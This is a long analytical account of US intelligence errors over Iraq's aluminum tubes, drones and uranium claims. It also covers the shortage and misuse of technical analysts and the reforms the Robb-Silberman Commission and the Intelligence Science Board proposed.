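The CIA was confident partly because the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center agreed. In September 2002 the center judged that the tubes were "highly unlikely" to be rocket bodies. It gave four reasons, and the commission and Senate investigators found problems with all of them.

The center thought the alloy was wrong for rockets, but Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries used it in their rockets, and Iraq had declared in 1996 that it did too. The center later told the Senate Intelligence Committee that lightweight rockets "typically use" this alloy. It also thought the tubes' walls were too thick, but they were the same thickness as those of Iraq's existing rocket. It called the tolerances (the permitted variations in size) excessive, but its analysts did not know the tolerances of the Nasser 81, the Medusa or comparable American rockets.

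The center also argued that 60,000 tubes were too few, because Iraq could fire that many rockets in less than a week. Its analyst did not know that Iraq had bought 160,000 in the 1980s and had not used them up by 1996. Iraq was making about 50 rockets a day, or about 10,000 a year, so 60,000 tubes would have lasted roughly six years.

The center's two main rocket analysts said that they had no access to IAEA information and had not received the Energy Department's reports, one of which gave the rocket's dimensions in August 2001. The commission thought that the analysts were used to studying Soviet weapons and "simply did not do their homework", and it blamed a "disturbing lack of diligence and technical expertise". The criticism of their diligence seems better supported than the criticism of their expertise, since most of the missing facts were already in US government files. The Pentagon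 also employed rocket designers, and when the CIA consulted some of them in January 2003, they said that the tubes were more precise than necessary but perfectly usable.

The center's mistake spread because others treated its opinion as independent confirmation. The CIA quoted it as the view of the national experts, and the CIA's contractors relied on it in their one-day review. The center's analyst had heard the Energy Department's position only from the CIA and the DIA, which both strongly disagreed with it.

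### What the tubes were for

The Iraq Survey Group concluded after the war that Iraq's efforts to make 81 mm rockets best explained the tubes. It found no evidence of a program to design a centrifuge with an 81 mm aluminum rotor. The former head of Iraq's centrifuge program told investigators that nobody in the country could have redesigned the centrifuge for these tubes, and that he would have hesitated "a million times" before trying. Iraq also had 500 tons of aluminum shafts 120 mm in diameter, from which it could have made larger and better rotors.

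The tolerances were the most suspicious feature of the order, and they came from the way Iraq's military industry worked. In 2000 the industry's chief, Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, set up a committee to find out why the rockets were so inaccurate. The committee decided, among other things, that the rockets varied too much in mass, and it tightened the specifications.

| Rocket body | Outer diameter | Inner diameter |
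|---|---|---|
| Original Italian rocket | 81.0 mm (+0.4 / −0) | 74.4 mm (+0.5 / −0) |
| Tubes bought from Germany, late 1980s | 81.0 mm (+0.2 / −0.2) | 74.4 mm (+0.1 / −0.3) |
| Iraq's requirement after 2000 | 81.0 mm (+0 / −0.1) | 74.4 mm (+0.1 / −0) |
| Iraqi-made tubes, 2003 | 81.0 mm (+0.2 / −0.1) | 74.4 mm (+0.2 / −0) |

The committee's head said one aim was to return to the original Italian design, but this cannot explain the new figures, because the Italian specification allowed four times as much variation in the outer diameter. Other accounts are more convincing. Some sources said committee members had tightened specifications to appear effective, without properly analyzing why the rockets scattered. The lead production engineer reportedly set one limit twice as tight as necessary because he feared having to pay for rejected parts, and Iraqi managers could go to prison for such debts.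 The coating and wrapping may have been a response to corrosion in the German tubes, which had been stored outdoors. Huwaysh had been angry when he saw them.

Some evidence does not fit the rocket explanation neatly. In January 2003 the Iraqi army approved looser specifications for tubes that Iraq had made itself, while its buyers were still asking foreign suppliers for the precise ones. The Iraq Survey Group attributed this to bureaucratic momentum. Former officials also contradicted each other and had obvious reasons to deny a nuclear purpose, but the rocket explanation does not depend on their word alone. Investigators had the drawings, and before the war the IAEA had used documents to match each approved change in the tolerances to a request to suppliers. Inspectors had also found 13,000 finished rockets.

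Analysts in Washington could hardly have guessed that the Iraqi engineers were afraid of their boss, but the Energy Department had offered a simpler explanation for the tight tolerances. It pointed out that inexperienced engineers often demand too much precision when they copy someone else's equipment. The department also noted that several of the tolerances were two to five times looser than it would expect for a centrifuge rotor. To turn the tubes into good rotors, Iraq would have had to machine away about two-thirds of the wall, losing some of the precision it had paid for.

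### Right about the tubes, wrong about the program

The Energy Department understood the tubes best but still agreed with the CIA that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. It based this judgment on the other evidence: Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, signs that it was reassembling its nuclear scientists, activity at suspect sites, and reports that it was seeking uranium in Africa. The commission found this judgment harder to defend than the department's view of the tubes.

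The equipment was dual-use, and there was no evidence that Iraq had obtained any of it. The department conceded that nothing linked the magnets to a nuclear program, and reporting connected them with missiles. Many of the staff at the planned magnet factory came from the old electromagnet program, not from centrifuge work as the Estimate claimed, and they probably had their jobs because they understood magnets. The CIA could produce no further evidence that scientists had recently moved back to Iraq's atomic energy commission. The Estimate also stated that Saddam had told the commission its responsibilities had doubled. He had said something like this, but in a televised speech about making medicines.

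The uranium reports came mainly from a foreign intelligence service, which said that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons. No other agency gave them much weight as evidence of a restarted program. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US Embassy in Rome documents about the supposed sale, and the State Department's intelligence bureau soon warned that they might be forged. CIA analysts did not obtain copies for months and then did not examine them closely. The IAEA recognized them as forgeries almost immediately after receiving them. The signatures were false, and one document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

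A former senior intelligence officer said that the Energy Department's position had "made sense politically but not substantively". The department's analyst admitted that it had not wanted to say before the war that Iraq wasn't rebuilding its nuclear program, but said that nobody had applied political pressure. Whatever the motive, the department's centrifuge specialists could do little to prevent the error. They could tell whether a tube would make a good rotor, but their expertise was little help in judging whether Iraq was rebuilding its program, which depended on purchasing records, staff lists and the reliability of a foreign report.

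The State Department's intelligence bureau came closest to the truth, although it had no nuclear laboratories. It accepted the Energy Department's technical analysis of the tubes, considered the remaining evidence, and concluded that Iraq's known activities did not "add up to a compelling case" for a comprehensive effort to acquire nuclear weapons. The bureau still wrongly thought Iraq was making at least a limited effort to acquire nuclear-related capabilities. But it recognized that the case was much weaker without the tubes, while the Energy Department, which had done the most to discredit the tubes as evidence, did not adjust its conclusion.

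### Drones and Libyan centrifuges

Analysts made a similar mistake with Iraq's small drones, which most agencies thought were probably meant to spread biological agents. In 1990 and 1991 Iraq had tried to turn a MiG-21 fighter into an unmanned aircraft for this purpose, as it later admitted. When Iraq began converting a jet trainer, the L-29, in the mid-1990s, analysts assumed that this continued the earlier project. After an L-29 crashed in late 2000, Iraq turned to small drones, and analysts assumed that these had the same purpose. Only one report from a human source said directly that the small drones were for chemical or biological weapons.

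The director of Air Force intelligence dissented, arguing that the drones were so small that they were probably meant mainly for reconnaissance, and that any drone could carry an agent. Iraq was also trying to buy reconnaissance equipment for them. WINPAC had discussed other possible uses in 2001, but the Estimate left most of this out because its subject was weapons of mass destruction. A reader could easily have thought that analysts had considered the harmless uses and rejected them.

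The claim that Iraq might use the drones against the United States rested on the order for mapping software that covered the United States. While the agencies were completing the Estimate, a CIA analyst interviewed the purchasing agent, who said he had ordered the maps by accident along with the autopilots. The analyst first thought he was lying, because the supplier's website did not offer them together, but then found that an earlier version of the site had. Several colleagues wanted to soften the statement that the order "strongly suggests" an interest in American targets. Their concerns reached CIA director George Tenet only after the board meeting that approved the Estimate, and he left the wording alone.

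The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had intended one type of small drone for reconnaissance and the other for electronic warfare. Both could have carried a biological agent, but investigators found no suitable sprayer and no sign of work on one. The agencies did better on ballistic missiles, although they overestimated the range of one type. The commission suggested that this was because analysts can answer some questions about missiles using technical sensors outside a country, but need people or communications inside it to learn how it plans to use a drone.

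The agencies made a different error about Libya. They knew a good deal about the centrifuge equipment Libya had bought, and they treated the purchases as a measure of its technical ability. Iraq's history should have discouraged this. With German help, Iraq produced about 60 steel rotors before the Gulf War, and only four passed inspection. According to the former head of the program, Iraqi engineers needed two and a half years to understand the working design they had obtained from abroad. An analyst who counted Iraq's purchases in 1989 would have overestimated what it could do with them, and Libya had far less experience.

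### How a technical mistake became a national judgment

Several habits of reasoning helped turn one analyst's misreading of a tube into a statement by the whole Intelligence Community. The mistake would have done limited harm if the agencies had contained it.

The first problem was layering, in which each judgment rests on the one before it. The nuclear section of the Estimate judged that the tubes were for centrifuges, so Iraq was rebuilding its enrichment program, so it would probably have a weapon between 2007 and 2009. Suppose the first judgment is 80 percent likely to be right, and each of the others is 80 percent likely if the one before it is right. The chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, but someone who reads only the final judgment, with the word "probably" attached, may take it to be 80 percent likely.

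The conclusion could still be true for some other reason, so its probability may be higher than 51 percent. An analyst who thinks so has to identify that reason and say how strong it is. For Iraq, the other possible reasons were the magnets, the scientists and the suspect sites.

The Estimate was also inconsistent: it used the tubes as evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program, but forecast a schedule that the government's enrichment experts thought the tubes could not meet. The forecast used an old calculation that Iraq would need five to seven years, with foreign help, to produce enough material for a bomb. The Energy Department had said that with these tubes, it would take much longer than that to build even a small group of machines able to enrich uranium by the gram.

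Analysts also reversed the burden of proof. WINPAC's nuclear analysts told the commission that only a very well-placed and reliable human source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program. The CIA had no such source in Iraq, so in practice nothing could have changed their minds. An intelligence estimate should describe what is probably true, and a rule that favors one answer makes it less accurate. The United Nations had a different task, and could reasonably require a government with a record of lying to prove that it had disarmed. The cover-story argument also favored one answer. When newspapers reported that US agencies disagreed about the tubes, the CIA suggested that Iraq might be exploiting the reports to disguise the tubes' true purpose.

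The wording of the Estimate then made the majority look stronger than it was. It described "most agencies" as believing that the tubes and other purchases were compelling evidence of a restarted program, and recorded the Energy Department's disagreement about the tubes in a parenthesis. At the coordination meeting, the CIA, the DIA, the NSA and the agency that analyzes satellite images had outnumbered the Energy and State Departments, although Energy knew the most about enriching uranium. The NSA and the imagery agency have no special knowledge of centrifuges, so the four votes mostly reflected WINPAC's analysis and the Army center's error about rockets.

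Officials outside the agencies simplified the matter further. On September 13, 2002, the *New York Times* quoted an administration official as saying that the best experts at laboratories such as Oak Ridge supported the CIA. Energy Department officials, including the head of Oak Ridge's intelligence unit, later told Senate investigators that the vast majority of the laboratories' experts did not support the CIA's view. Before the war, President Bush and senior officials widely described the tubes as key centrifuge components (Albright 2003, *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes*). Tenet told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he had not known about the dispute until mid-September 2002, almost a year and a half after it began.

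Finally, analysts rarely said that they did not have enough evidence to answer the question. They had good reason to be reluctant, since policymakers need a conclusion and, as the commission acknowledged, too many qualifications make an analysis useless. Analysts also knew that American troops might soon face whatever Iraq had, so they leaned toward the worst case, but they did not tell readers of the Estimate. The CIA's Counterterrorism Center, by contrast, told readers that its paper on possible links between Iraq and al-Qaeda was an aggressive attempt to connect scattered evidence.

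The State Department's bureau showed that an agency could admit ignorance in a National Intelligence Estimate. It wrote that it could not predict when Iraq would have a nuclear weapon, because it was unwilling to set a timeline for work that it did not "now see happening". Its answer gave policymakers less to act on than a date between 2007 and 2009, but it accurately described what the agencies knew.

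## The shortage of scientists and engineers among intelligence analysts

The analysts who argued over Iraq's aluminum tubes were part of a larger group that assessed foreign research, engineering and weapons for the US government. The Robb-Silberman Commission concluded that this group's work had not kept up with changing threats to the country. One senior administration official told the commission's staff that the agencies' analysis of foreign science and weapons was "pretty poor" and "mediocre at best".

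The commissioners complained in particular that analysts often described a foreign technology without connecting it to the adversary's plans, strategy or other capabilities. The Iraqi drones are an example, since their ability to carry a biological agent did not show policymakers what Iraq meant to do with them.

The commission named five areas of most concern: biological attacks, nuclear threats, cyber warfare, the effect of commercial technology on foreign threats, and Chinese "technology leapfrogging", which means skipping a generation of technology to adopt a newer one. It took them from a longer list in the Intelligence Science Board's *The State of Science and Technology Analysis in the Intelligence Community* (2004), which was offered as an illustration and also included global warming, energy supplies and attacks in space. Neither panel published anything about how well the agencies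 covered each area, so the list shows what experts worried about in 2004 but little about where the agencies were weakest.

Apart from that study, the commission cited only five interviews with officials to support its finding. Outsiders could not read the study until the CIA released a censored copy in September 2018.

### Why the Cold War model stopped working

The Intelligence Science Board was a panel of about 25 outside experts in fields ranging from biology to law. According to *Intelligence Science Board*, a Federation of American Scientists reference page, the panel advised intelligence leaders from August 2002 until the Director of National Intelligence disbanded it in 2010. Almost all of its reports were secret, and the Federation of American Scientists (2009) found it hard to say whether it had any influence.

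Lawrence Gershwin, the National Intelligence Council's senior officer for science and technology, requested the 2004 study, and a task force of the Board wrote it. Its members included people from the RAND Corporation, Los Alamos National Laboratory and the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, whose analysts had misjudged Iraq's rockets. The task force's instructions stated that the number of science and technology analysts had "decreased dramatically" since the end of the Cold War, so it started from the premise of a shortage.

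Its main argument was that the old way of doing this work had depended on governments employing the experts. During the Cold War, the American and Soviet governments paid for and controlled the most important technologies, such as missiles, submarines, bombers and space systems, and nearly all the people who understood them worked for one or the other. An American analyst with a question about a Soviet missile could ask an American missile engineer who already had a security clearance. The two countries were also trying to build much the same things, so American engineers' successes and failures were a reasonable guide to what Soviet engineers could do.

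By 2004 companies were developing the fastest-changing technologies, including information technology and biotechnology, and selling them worldwide. The task force took its figures from the National Science Board, which oversees the government's main funder of basic research. Industry paid for 68 percent of American research and development in 2000, whereas the federal government's share had peaked in the early 1960s. Across the industrialized countries, governments' share of research funding fell from about 45 percent in the mid-1980s to less than a third in 1998. Fifteen countries were among the top three suppliers of American imports in at least one of 11 categories of advanced technology. *The R&D Future of Intelligence*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how most of the world's research took place in the United States with federal money when the US government founded its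 intelligence agencies, and how most of it later took place abroad.

These figures are solid, but they show only that research had moved. The task force still had to argue that this weakened intelligence. It argued that the best experts now worked for companies and universities, usually without a clearance, and that foreign buyers could legally get dual-use equipment and knowledge. It thought that telling a drug plant from a biological weapons plant could take more expertise than the agencies had. Policymakers also read about technical advances in the press every day. An official who read that an attack had shut down some government computers needed an analyst to explain whether this was a nuisance or a sign of something much worse, but the agencies tended to supply more fragments of information.

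The task force concluded that the United States was "more likely to be surprised than ever before". By technological surprise it meant either an unexpected use of a known technology or an unforeseen breakthrough outside American control. The argument is plausible, but the task force's examples barely test it. It cited two recent failures, Iraq's weapons and the anthrax letters of 2001, and neither involved a new commercial technology. The dispute over Iraq's aluminum tubes concerned rockets from the 1980s and centrifuge designs from the 1940s and 1950s. The government employed plenty of people who understood both, so the Cold War system should have handled this kind of problem well.

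The task force admitted that it could not find a current shortfall serious enough to count as a national crisis. It explained that science and technology analysts work on problems that are still years away, and that nobody would know the preparation had been inadequate until a surprise occurred. This explanation is fair, but it means readers have to judge the warning by its reasoning, because no evidence available in 2004 could have refuted it.

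One commission member thought the others had been too cautious. In an appendix, he questioned whether intelligence agencies could do this work at all, even with more money, better collection and better cooperation. He thought the country's scientists should take the lead in judging technological threats, starting from what is feasible, because secret information would usually be only a small part of what anyone needed to know. He also reported that a Chinese general had said China deliberately avoided imitating the United States so that Americans would not recognize what they saw. This secondhand account of one unnamed officer's remark is weak evidence, but if even a few governments behaved this way, analysts could no longer rely on American experience as a guide.

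His colleagues accepted part of this. They wrote that probably all the valuable information about genetic engineering was in the public literature, and that the agencies were therefore poorly placed to warn policymakers about it, however much they improved. The member acknowledged the main objection to his view, that estimates of what is feasible tend to exaggerate threats. For example, nearly everything the agencies accused Iraq of doing in 2002 was feasible, and their mistake was to think Iraq was doing it.

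### What the staffing evidence can support

The task force's best source on the workforce was the Science and Technology Intelligence Committee, an interagency group that surveyed the agencies' technical staff in 1998 and 2002. The committee compared ten organizations across 1991, 1996 and 2001. It reported that the agencies were still short of technical staff, covered some key technologies thinly, and had an aging workforce whose education appeared inadequate.

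The CIA blacked out the charts in the released copy, so readers know the direction of the trends but not their size. Other figures are consistent with a real decline. The commission found that the number of analysts of all kinds fell by more than 33 percent between the late 1980s and the late 1990s, and that many of the best left because they could easily find other jobs. Mark Lowenthal, the senior official responsible for analysis across the agencies, said in 2004 that the Intelligence Community was 23 percent smaller than ten years earlier. He described "missing classes" of people the agencies had never hired, who should by then have been experienced mid-level staff. Neither figure counts scientists separately, so they don't show whether technical analysis suffered more than analysis of politics or economics.

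In June 2003 the committee also asked several dozen technical analysts to rate the work in their own subjects. They scored how well the agencies met policymakers' needs, the amount of information available, the depth of analysis, the systems for requesting and distributing information, and the prospects. The CIA withheld the results, which would call for caution anyway. Most analysts rated only one or two technologies, so some of the scores probably came from a handful of people, and the analysts were judging their own work when a poor score might bring more money.

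The agencies added 47 posts for science and technology analysts over fiscal years 2002 to 2005, the only figure left unredacted. The Intelligence Science Board called this a very modest increase and estimated that "perhaps several dozen" more were still needed. If that estimate was right, the agencies were not very short of people, and the 47 posts had closed part of the gap. The released text does not give the total number of these analysts, so readers cannot tell whether 47 posts was an increase of 2 percent or 20.

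The task force acknowledged that its estimate was little more than an impression. Nobody had a method for calculating how many technical analysts the agencies needed. The agencies did not track the scientific questions they failed to answer or answered badly, and their personnel departments could not easily say how many science and technology analysts they employed or what those analysts specialized in. People who thought there were too few usually compared the current number with the Cold War number. The task force called this comparison "troubling" in one place and not very meaningful in another.

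A new database, the Analytic Resources Catalog, was supposed to settle the matter, but the task force could print only empty tables showing what it would eventually contain. One row was for analysts with scientific training who were not working on scientific subjects. That figure would have been the most useful in the study, because it would have shown whether the agencies could improve their technical analysis by reassigning people or would have to hire. The catalog was also too coarse, because it put everyone who worked on "emerging and disruptive technologies" in a single category.

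The task force observed that only a very small number of analysts, "often one", had technical expertise in any given subject. It gave no figures, but this is still one of the more convincing points in the study because the task force explained how the harm happens. When an office has one expert, no colleague can challenge that person's assumptions, and those assumptions affect what analysts ask collectors to look for. Information that might support a different answer then never arrives, or seems irrelevant when it does. The CIA's reliance on one centrifuge analyst for its view of the tubes fits this pattern. Other agencies had experts of their own in that case, but outside experts reduce the danger only if someone listens to them.

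The task force attributed the failure over the tubes to the absence of the right scientists. It thought several respected people from the nuclear weapons laboratories might have resolved the matter objectively and without public controversy if they had joined the "inner councils" debating Iraq's program. This is too optimistic, because the Energy Department's analysts argued their case at the meeting that coordinated the Estimate, and the other agencies outvoted them.

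The task force was right in the narrower sense that laboratory scientists had little contact with the people forming the CIA's opinion. But the government already employed those scientists, so the episode is evidence that the agencies used their experts badly and almost no evidence about whether they had enough.

### Biological weapons

The agencies had far less expertise to draw on in biology than in nuclear weapons. The commission pointed out that an analyst studying a foreign nuclear weapons program can consult thousands of Americans who run such a program every day. The United States had ended its offensive biological weapons program 35 years earlier, so no one was still doing that work. Biology also had no equivalent of JASON, a group of distinguished scientists who receive secret briefings and write secret studies. The Defense Department founded JASON around 1960, when the physicists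 of the Second World War were aging and younger ones had weaker ties to the government. For advice on biology, the agencies relied on unpaid outsiders and on staff scientists who had not published research in more than a decade.

The commissioners thought the agencies were less prepared for biological weapons than for any other mass-casualty threat. They found that analysts made too little use of experts in universities, companies and public health, and even of those in the Energy Department's laboratories and the CIA's own Directorate of Science and Technology. CIA analysts agreed that their agency dealt poorly with outsiders. One senior intelligence officer said that biological weapons analysts had an "institutional bias against creative war-gaming" and rarely tested alternative hypotheses systematically.

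The DIA had a small program called Bio-Chem 2020, in which researchers wrote short papers on emerging biological threats. Officials liked it, but one at the National Security Council called it a "cottage program". A more important limitation than its size was that the scientists wrote about threats in general and did not review the agencies' analysis of particular countries or groups, so they had no chance to catch mistakes in actual estimates.

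Scientists were sometimes reluctant to help with intelligence too. A senior official at the National Institutes of Health, the government's main medical research agency, complained that the agency received poor intelligence on biological weapons and had no regular forum for discussing it. This made it harder to decide which vaccines to develop. When the commission's staff suggested that the institutes could analyze public sources themselves to identify the most likely threats, the same official was immediately reluctant. Meanwhile, the government was paying for a great deal of biological expertise. It spent about $14.5 billion on civilian defense against biological attack in fiscal years 2001 to 2004, mostly through the health and homeland security departments, but only a fraction went to new ways of collecting intelligence.

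More biologists probably would not have prevented the known errors. In the Curveball case, experts had already confirmed that the design of the mobile plants would work, and a biologist who agreed would probably have added to the false confidence.

Al-Qaeda's program in Afghanistan is a better argument for expertise. The commission wrote that the agencies could have learned a considerable amount about the program before the war from public or government sources, but were badly organized to follow such information. The examples are secret, but a person who knows the field might notice a suspicious job, course or equipment order that means nothing to a general analyst. In this area a lack of expertise can look like a lack of information, because people who do not recognize a clue will not collect it.

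The commissioners nevertheless judged the weaknesses of biological analysis minor compared with those of collection. A senior official in the CIA's Counterproliferation Division told them that the agency knew no more about the threat than it had five years before, and that "five years from now we will know even less". Better scientists could have helped collectors choose where to look and told policymakers how little the evidence supported, but they could not have made up for the lack of sources.

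### Daily reporting and long research

Even the scientists the agencies employed had trouble finding time to use their training. The agencies often rewarded analysts for the number of items they wrote, and the most prestigious items appeared in the President's Daily Brief. One analyst said that an office with nothing in the Brief had a "bare" cupboard. The items had to be short, and editors generally considered technical assessments too cumbersome. The briefers usually had no technical background and would have struggled to answer questions from the president. Some technical papers reached senior officials separately, but the commission thought that leaving them out of the Brief led analysts to see this work as less important.

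Analysts spent much of their remaining time reading. A 1994 CIA study found that they had to scan 200 to 300 documents in two hours each day, or one every 24 to 36 seconds, just to find something worth writing about. The commission reasoned that if the volume had only doubled since then, and analysts also had to look for connections among names, telephone numbers and events, monitoring new information would fill the whole working day.

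One analyst of Iraq's weapons told the commission that demand for current reporting had become so intense that he gave up long-term research and then stopped reading his incoming intelligence. A junior colleague with no expertise in the subject picked out what might interest him. The commission called this an unusually dramatic example and kept its statistics on the problem for the classified report, so the public evidence consists mostly of interviews. The interviews agree with each other, and people outside the commission had noticed the same problem. A speaker at a Potomac Institute seminar on intelligence reform feared that "production is driving out analysis" and thought a small expert workforce would always outperform a large inexperienced one.

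This pressure harms technical subjects more than others. An analyst can report on a foreign election or a military clash the same day, but a laboratory may work for years without any event worth reporting. The Intelligence Science Board observed that many problems in science and technology need attention from mid-level officials long before they would interest a president, and that agencies will neglect these problems if they judge analysis by whether it appears in the Brief. The commission found the same attitude toward poorly guarded nuclear material in the former Soviet Union, which was not treated as a crisis because no theft had yet been reported.

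The pressure also drove technical analysts away. Managers told the commission that they had great difficulty keeping these analysts, who had joined to work in their own specialties but were moved to more urgent subjects that interested them less. Hiring more scientists would have done little good while this continued.

Lack of time does not explain everything, though. The CIA's analysts had almost 18 months to check their first answer about the tubes but kept repeating it, partly because they were in the habit of constantly producing reports and partly because they weren't curious about whether the answer was right.

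### Numbers, quality or access

The evidence for a simple shortage of technical analysts is weak. Nobody could say how many there were or how many were needed, and the only estimate of the shortfall was a few dozen. The United States was not short of scientists either. Marshall, Coffey and colleagues (2004), in *The Science and Engineering Workforce and National Security*, saw no crisis in the national supply, although they worried about the long decline in federal spending on research relative to the economy.

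The agencies had trouble attracting good people. The National Research Council's *Science and Technology Workforce* (2001) reported that in 1998 starting salaries were 25 to 30 percent higher in industrial laboratories than in the Defense Department's, a gap of $10,000 to $20,000 a year. Those figures are for laboratory staff, but intelligence agencies were recruiting from the same graduates. In a news story circulated in 2001 by the mailing list Information Security News, intelligence officials seeking help from technical experts admitted that they had little or no money to offer and appealed to patriotism. Mary Scott, the chief scientist for the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, said that serious problems with technical analysis had been apparent for about three years. The following year, her center's rocket analysts were wrong about Iraq's aluminum tubes.

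There is reasonable evidence that quality declined, if quality means experience. After a decade of little hiring, the agencies had many beginners and few people to teach them, and the commission thought they had lost more knowledge than the fall in staff numbers suggested. But a lack of scientific knowledge seldom caused the mistakes on Iraq. Analysts saw the chemical mistake in the report about sarin from a castor oil factory, but explained it away. A colleague who was free to say that the evidence was bad would have helped them more than a chemistry course.

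Access to outside experts is the best-supported explanation in commercial technology and biology. No agency could hire specialists in every field that companies were developing. The agencies knew this and already spent money on outside help. The Science and Technology Expert Partnership completed 95 projects in four years on $2 million to $2.5 million a year, or roughly $100,000 per project. The CIA's analytic directorate set aside $34 million over five years for outside experts, conferences and simulations on all subjects. The Army's center in Virginia hired university professors part-time.

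Papers commissioned from outside experts stayed in the office that had paid for them. An analyst who worked on bioterrorism could not find out that another office had commissioned a paper on the subject, or get a copy. The Intelligence Science Board thought outside experts were less likely than analysts to "think diabolically" about how someone might misuse a technology. A biologist who studies a virus to cure a disease, for example, may not think about weapons. The Board thought outside experts were also less likely to understand a foreign government well enough to ask the right questions.

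An agency therefore needs some specialists of its own to decide which outsiders to ask, and general analysts who can recognize when a question is scientific. The task force remarked that even if the agencies hired a thousand new technical analysts, the other analysts would not necessarily know how to use them. That seems the most useful point in the study, and the tubes dispute shows that it applies to weapons as much as to commercial technology.

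Later panels raised the problem again. In a 2006 study, the Board wrote that neither the intelligence agencies nor the country's scientific institutions had offered a workable strategy for bringing more science into intelligence (reported in Federation of American Scientists, 2011). In 2013, a national commission on intelligence research was still asking for renewed emphasis on scientific and technical intelligence (Federation of American Scientists, 2013). The repetition suggests that the weakness was real and lasting, but a panel that cannot measure a shortage will also have difficulty noticing when it has ended.

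## What the commission recommended and what was done

The Robb-Silberman Commission made 74 recommendations, only one of which dealt specifically with technical analysis. The commission asked the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) to put one person in charge of improving scientific and weapons analysis across all the agencies and reporting periodically on its condition. It also advised the agencies to hire more analysts with technical training, invite outside experts to review their work, and set aside money for long studies of emerging technologies. To guard against surprise, it proposed that analysts play the adversary in exercises and simulate crises.

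This proposal included no hiring target, budget or authority over the agencies, so a DNI could satisfy much of it by giving someone a title. The commission's more practical ideas were in its recommendations on managing analysts and on biological weapons.

### How the commission wanted the agencies to work

The commission had found that no person or office was responsible for getting the answer right on the most pressing subjects. It proposed mission managers, officials on the DNI's staff who would each be responsible for one subject. A mission manager would know which agencies had experts and what information was missing, chair the board that told collectors what to look for, and make sure reports set out disagreements and the reasons for them. A mission manager for Iraq's weapons should have learned of the aluminum tubes dispute earlier than CIA director George Tenet did, and would have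 known that the centrifuge specialists worked for the Energy Department.

Mission managers would write little analysis themselves, because the commission feared that an official who both managed analysts and competed with them would push everyone toward one view. It admitted that a manager with strong opinions might do this anyway. Managers would also need a directory of analysts' skills. The agencies had contributed to an earlier directory only on condition that other agencies could not see their entries.

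For nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, the mission manager would head a new National Counter Proliferation Center. The December 2004 intelligence law had envisioned a large center with its own analysts, modeled on the counterterrorism center. The commission wanted fewer than 100 people to coordinate the work of analysts who stayed in their own agencies, because a large center could crowd out competing views.

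Several proposals concerned outside expertise and time to think. The agencies already hired outsiders, but the CIA contractors who reviewed the tubes in September 2002 had worked for one side of the dispute and finished in a day. The commission proposed at least one not-for-profit research institute that the agencies would fund but mostly not control. It would study long-term questions, pay experts more than the agencies usually could, and serve every agency, so that nobody could suspect its experts of working to support one agency's view. A second institute could compete with the first and make it harder for the agencies to bring either under their control. Both would still depend on money from the agencies they were supposed to challenge.

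The commission proposed a new unit under the National Intelligence Council that analysts with no time for research could join, usually for two years. At least half of its staff would be on loan from other offices, so they would know what policymakers were asking about and would take what they learned back to those offices.

The commission also wanted about 50 analysts who specialized in unclassified information. They would work in ordinary offices, find public sources for their colleagues, and write reports that combined public and secret material. The commission called them "evange-analysts" and expected to need them only until other analysts had learned their methods. A specialist of this kind might have found some of the public information about al-Qaeda's biological program before the war in Afghanistan.

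The commission recommended that the DNI assign someone to argue against the prevailing view on important questions. It wanted different people to do this each time because it thought a permanent office of dissenters would lose credibility and develop biases of its own. It also proposed that the agencies store each analysis with its sources attached, so that when a collector withdrew a report, a warning would appear on the report and on everything that cited it, as legal databases had done for decades. Such a system would probably have kept the claims of a fabricator, whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had disowned in May 2002, out of that October's Estimate.

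The proposals on biology were more detailed. A paid group of leading life scientists would advise the DNI. Other biologists and health professionals would work part-time for the government, reviewing analysis of biological weapons and answering analysts' questions. These reviewers would have filled the most obvious gap, because the Defense Intelligence Agency's outside scientists did not check actual estimates. Young researchers would receive one or two years of funding for unclassified work, and graduate students would receive scholarships in return for later service. A deputy in the proliferation center would direct the search for information on biological weapons, which was then split among at least three parts of the CIA's clandestine service.

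The commission thought regulation could produce more information on biology than the intelligence agencies could collect alone. It suggested that the United States extend its laboratory safety and security rules to foreign institutions with American commercial ties, and threaten those that refused with costlier inspections or weaker patent protection. The rules would have reached companies and universities that wanted American business, but not a terrorist group's secret laboratory.

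### The Intelligence Science Board's remedies

The Intelligence Science Board had favored cheaper measures in its April 2004 study. Its first proposal was to bring leading scientists into the agencies for at least two years. The scientists would sit with analysts, learn what intelligence work needed, and help the analysts choose better outside advisers. They would then return to their laboratories, keep their security clearances, and remain available for questions.

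The Board tested the idea on staff at the National Security Council and both congressional intelligence committees, and called their response "overwhelmingly positive, even embarrassingly so". CIA staff also liked it, provided that someone else found the scientists and got them cleared. Finding and clearing them was the main obstacle, so the Board wanted one office to do it for all the agencies.

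Its other proposals included a shared record of work by outside experts, a proper census of technical analysts, and better careers for them. The Board complained that the agencies had given career paths only "lip service" when an earlier advisory panel raised the subject. It also wanted a small continuing effort to work out what the early signs of improbable but catastrophic threats, such as antimatter weapons, would look like.

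The Board's most important proposal for avoiding another failure like Iraq was competitive analysis, in which separate groups examine the same question independently. It argued that analysts who hold a single assumption will treat information that fits a different one as irrelevant, so the first benefit of a second group is that it can notice what the first would dismiss. It suggested reopening controversial recent cases with different starting assumptions, to see whether analysts could defend another answer. It admitted that competitive analysis costs money and that it could not say how much of this analysis would be enough.

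### Whether scientists outside the agencies should lead

The minority view in Appendix A of the same study expresses doubt that any of this would be enough, and calls for the country's scientists to take the lead in judging technological threats. During the Cold War, Soviet missile fields and tests were large enough to see, and American engineers could narrow the possibilities from their own experience, so a modest amount of intelligence could answer the remaining questions.

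By 2004 both advantages had weakened. Adversaries were more varied and might be trying things that American weapons laboratories never had. Analysts had more possibilities to consider and needed more evidence to choose among them, but the evidence was harder to collect because the work was smaller and often dual-use. The author's example was the difficulty of learning "what is in some bathtub in Algeria". To show how large a change it might take to put scientists in the lead, the author imagined giving the job to the president's science advisor, who would have a staff about the size of the White House science office and would draw on researchers across the country. The advisor and the head of US intelligence would be jointly responsible for combining the scientists' judgments with secret information. One model was a group at an Air Force base in New Mexico that had spent years working out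 how countries with little technology might defeat American missile defenses. The author was illustrating the idea, not recommending this arrangement, and suggested starting with a pilot project on one limited question.

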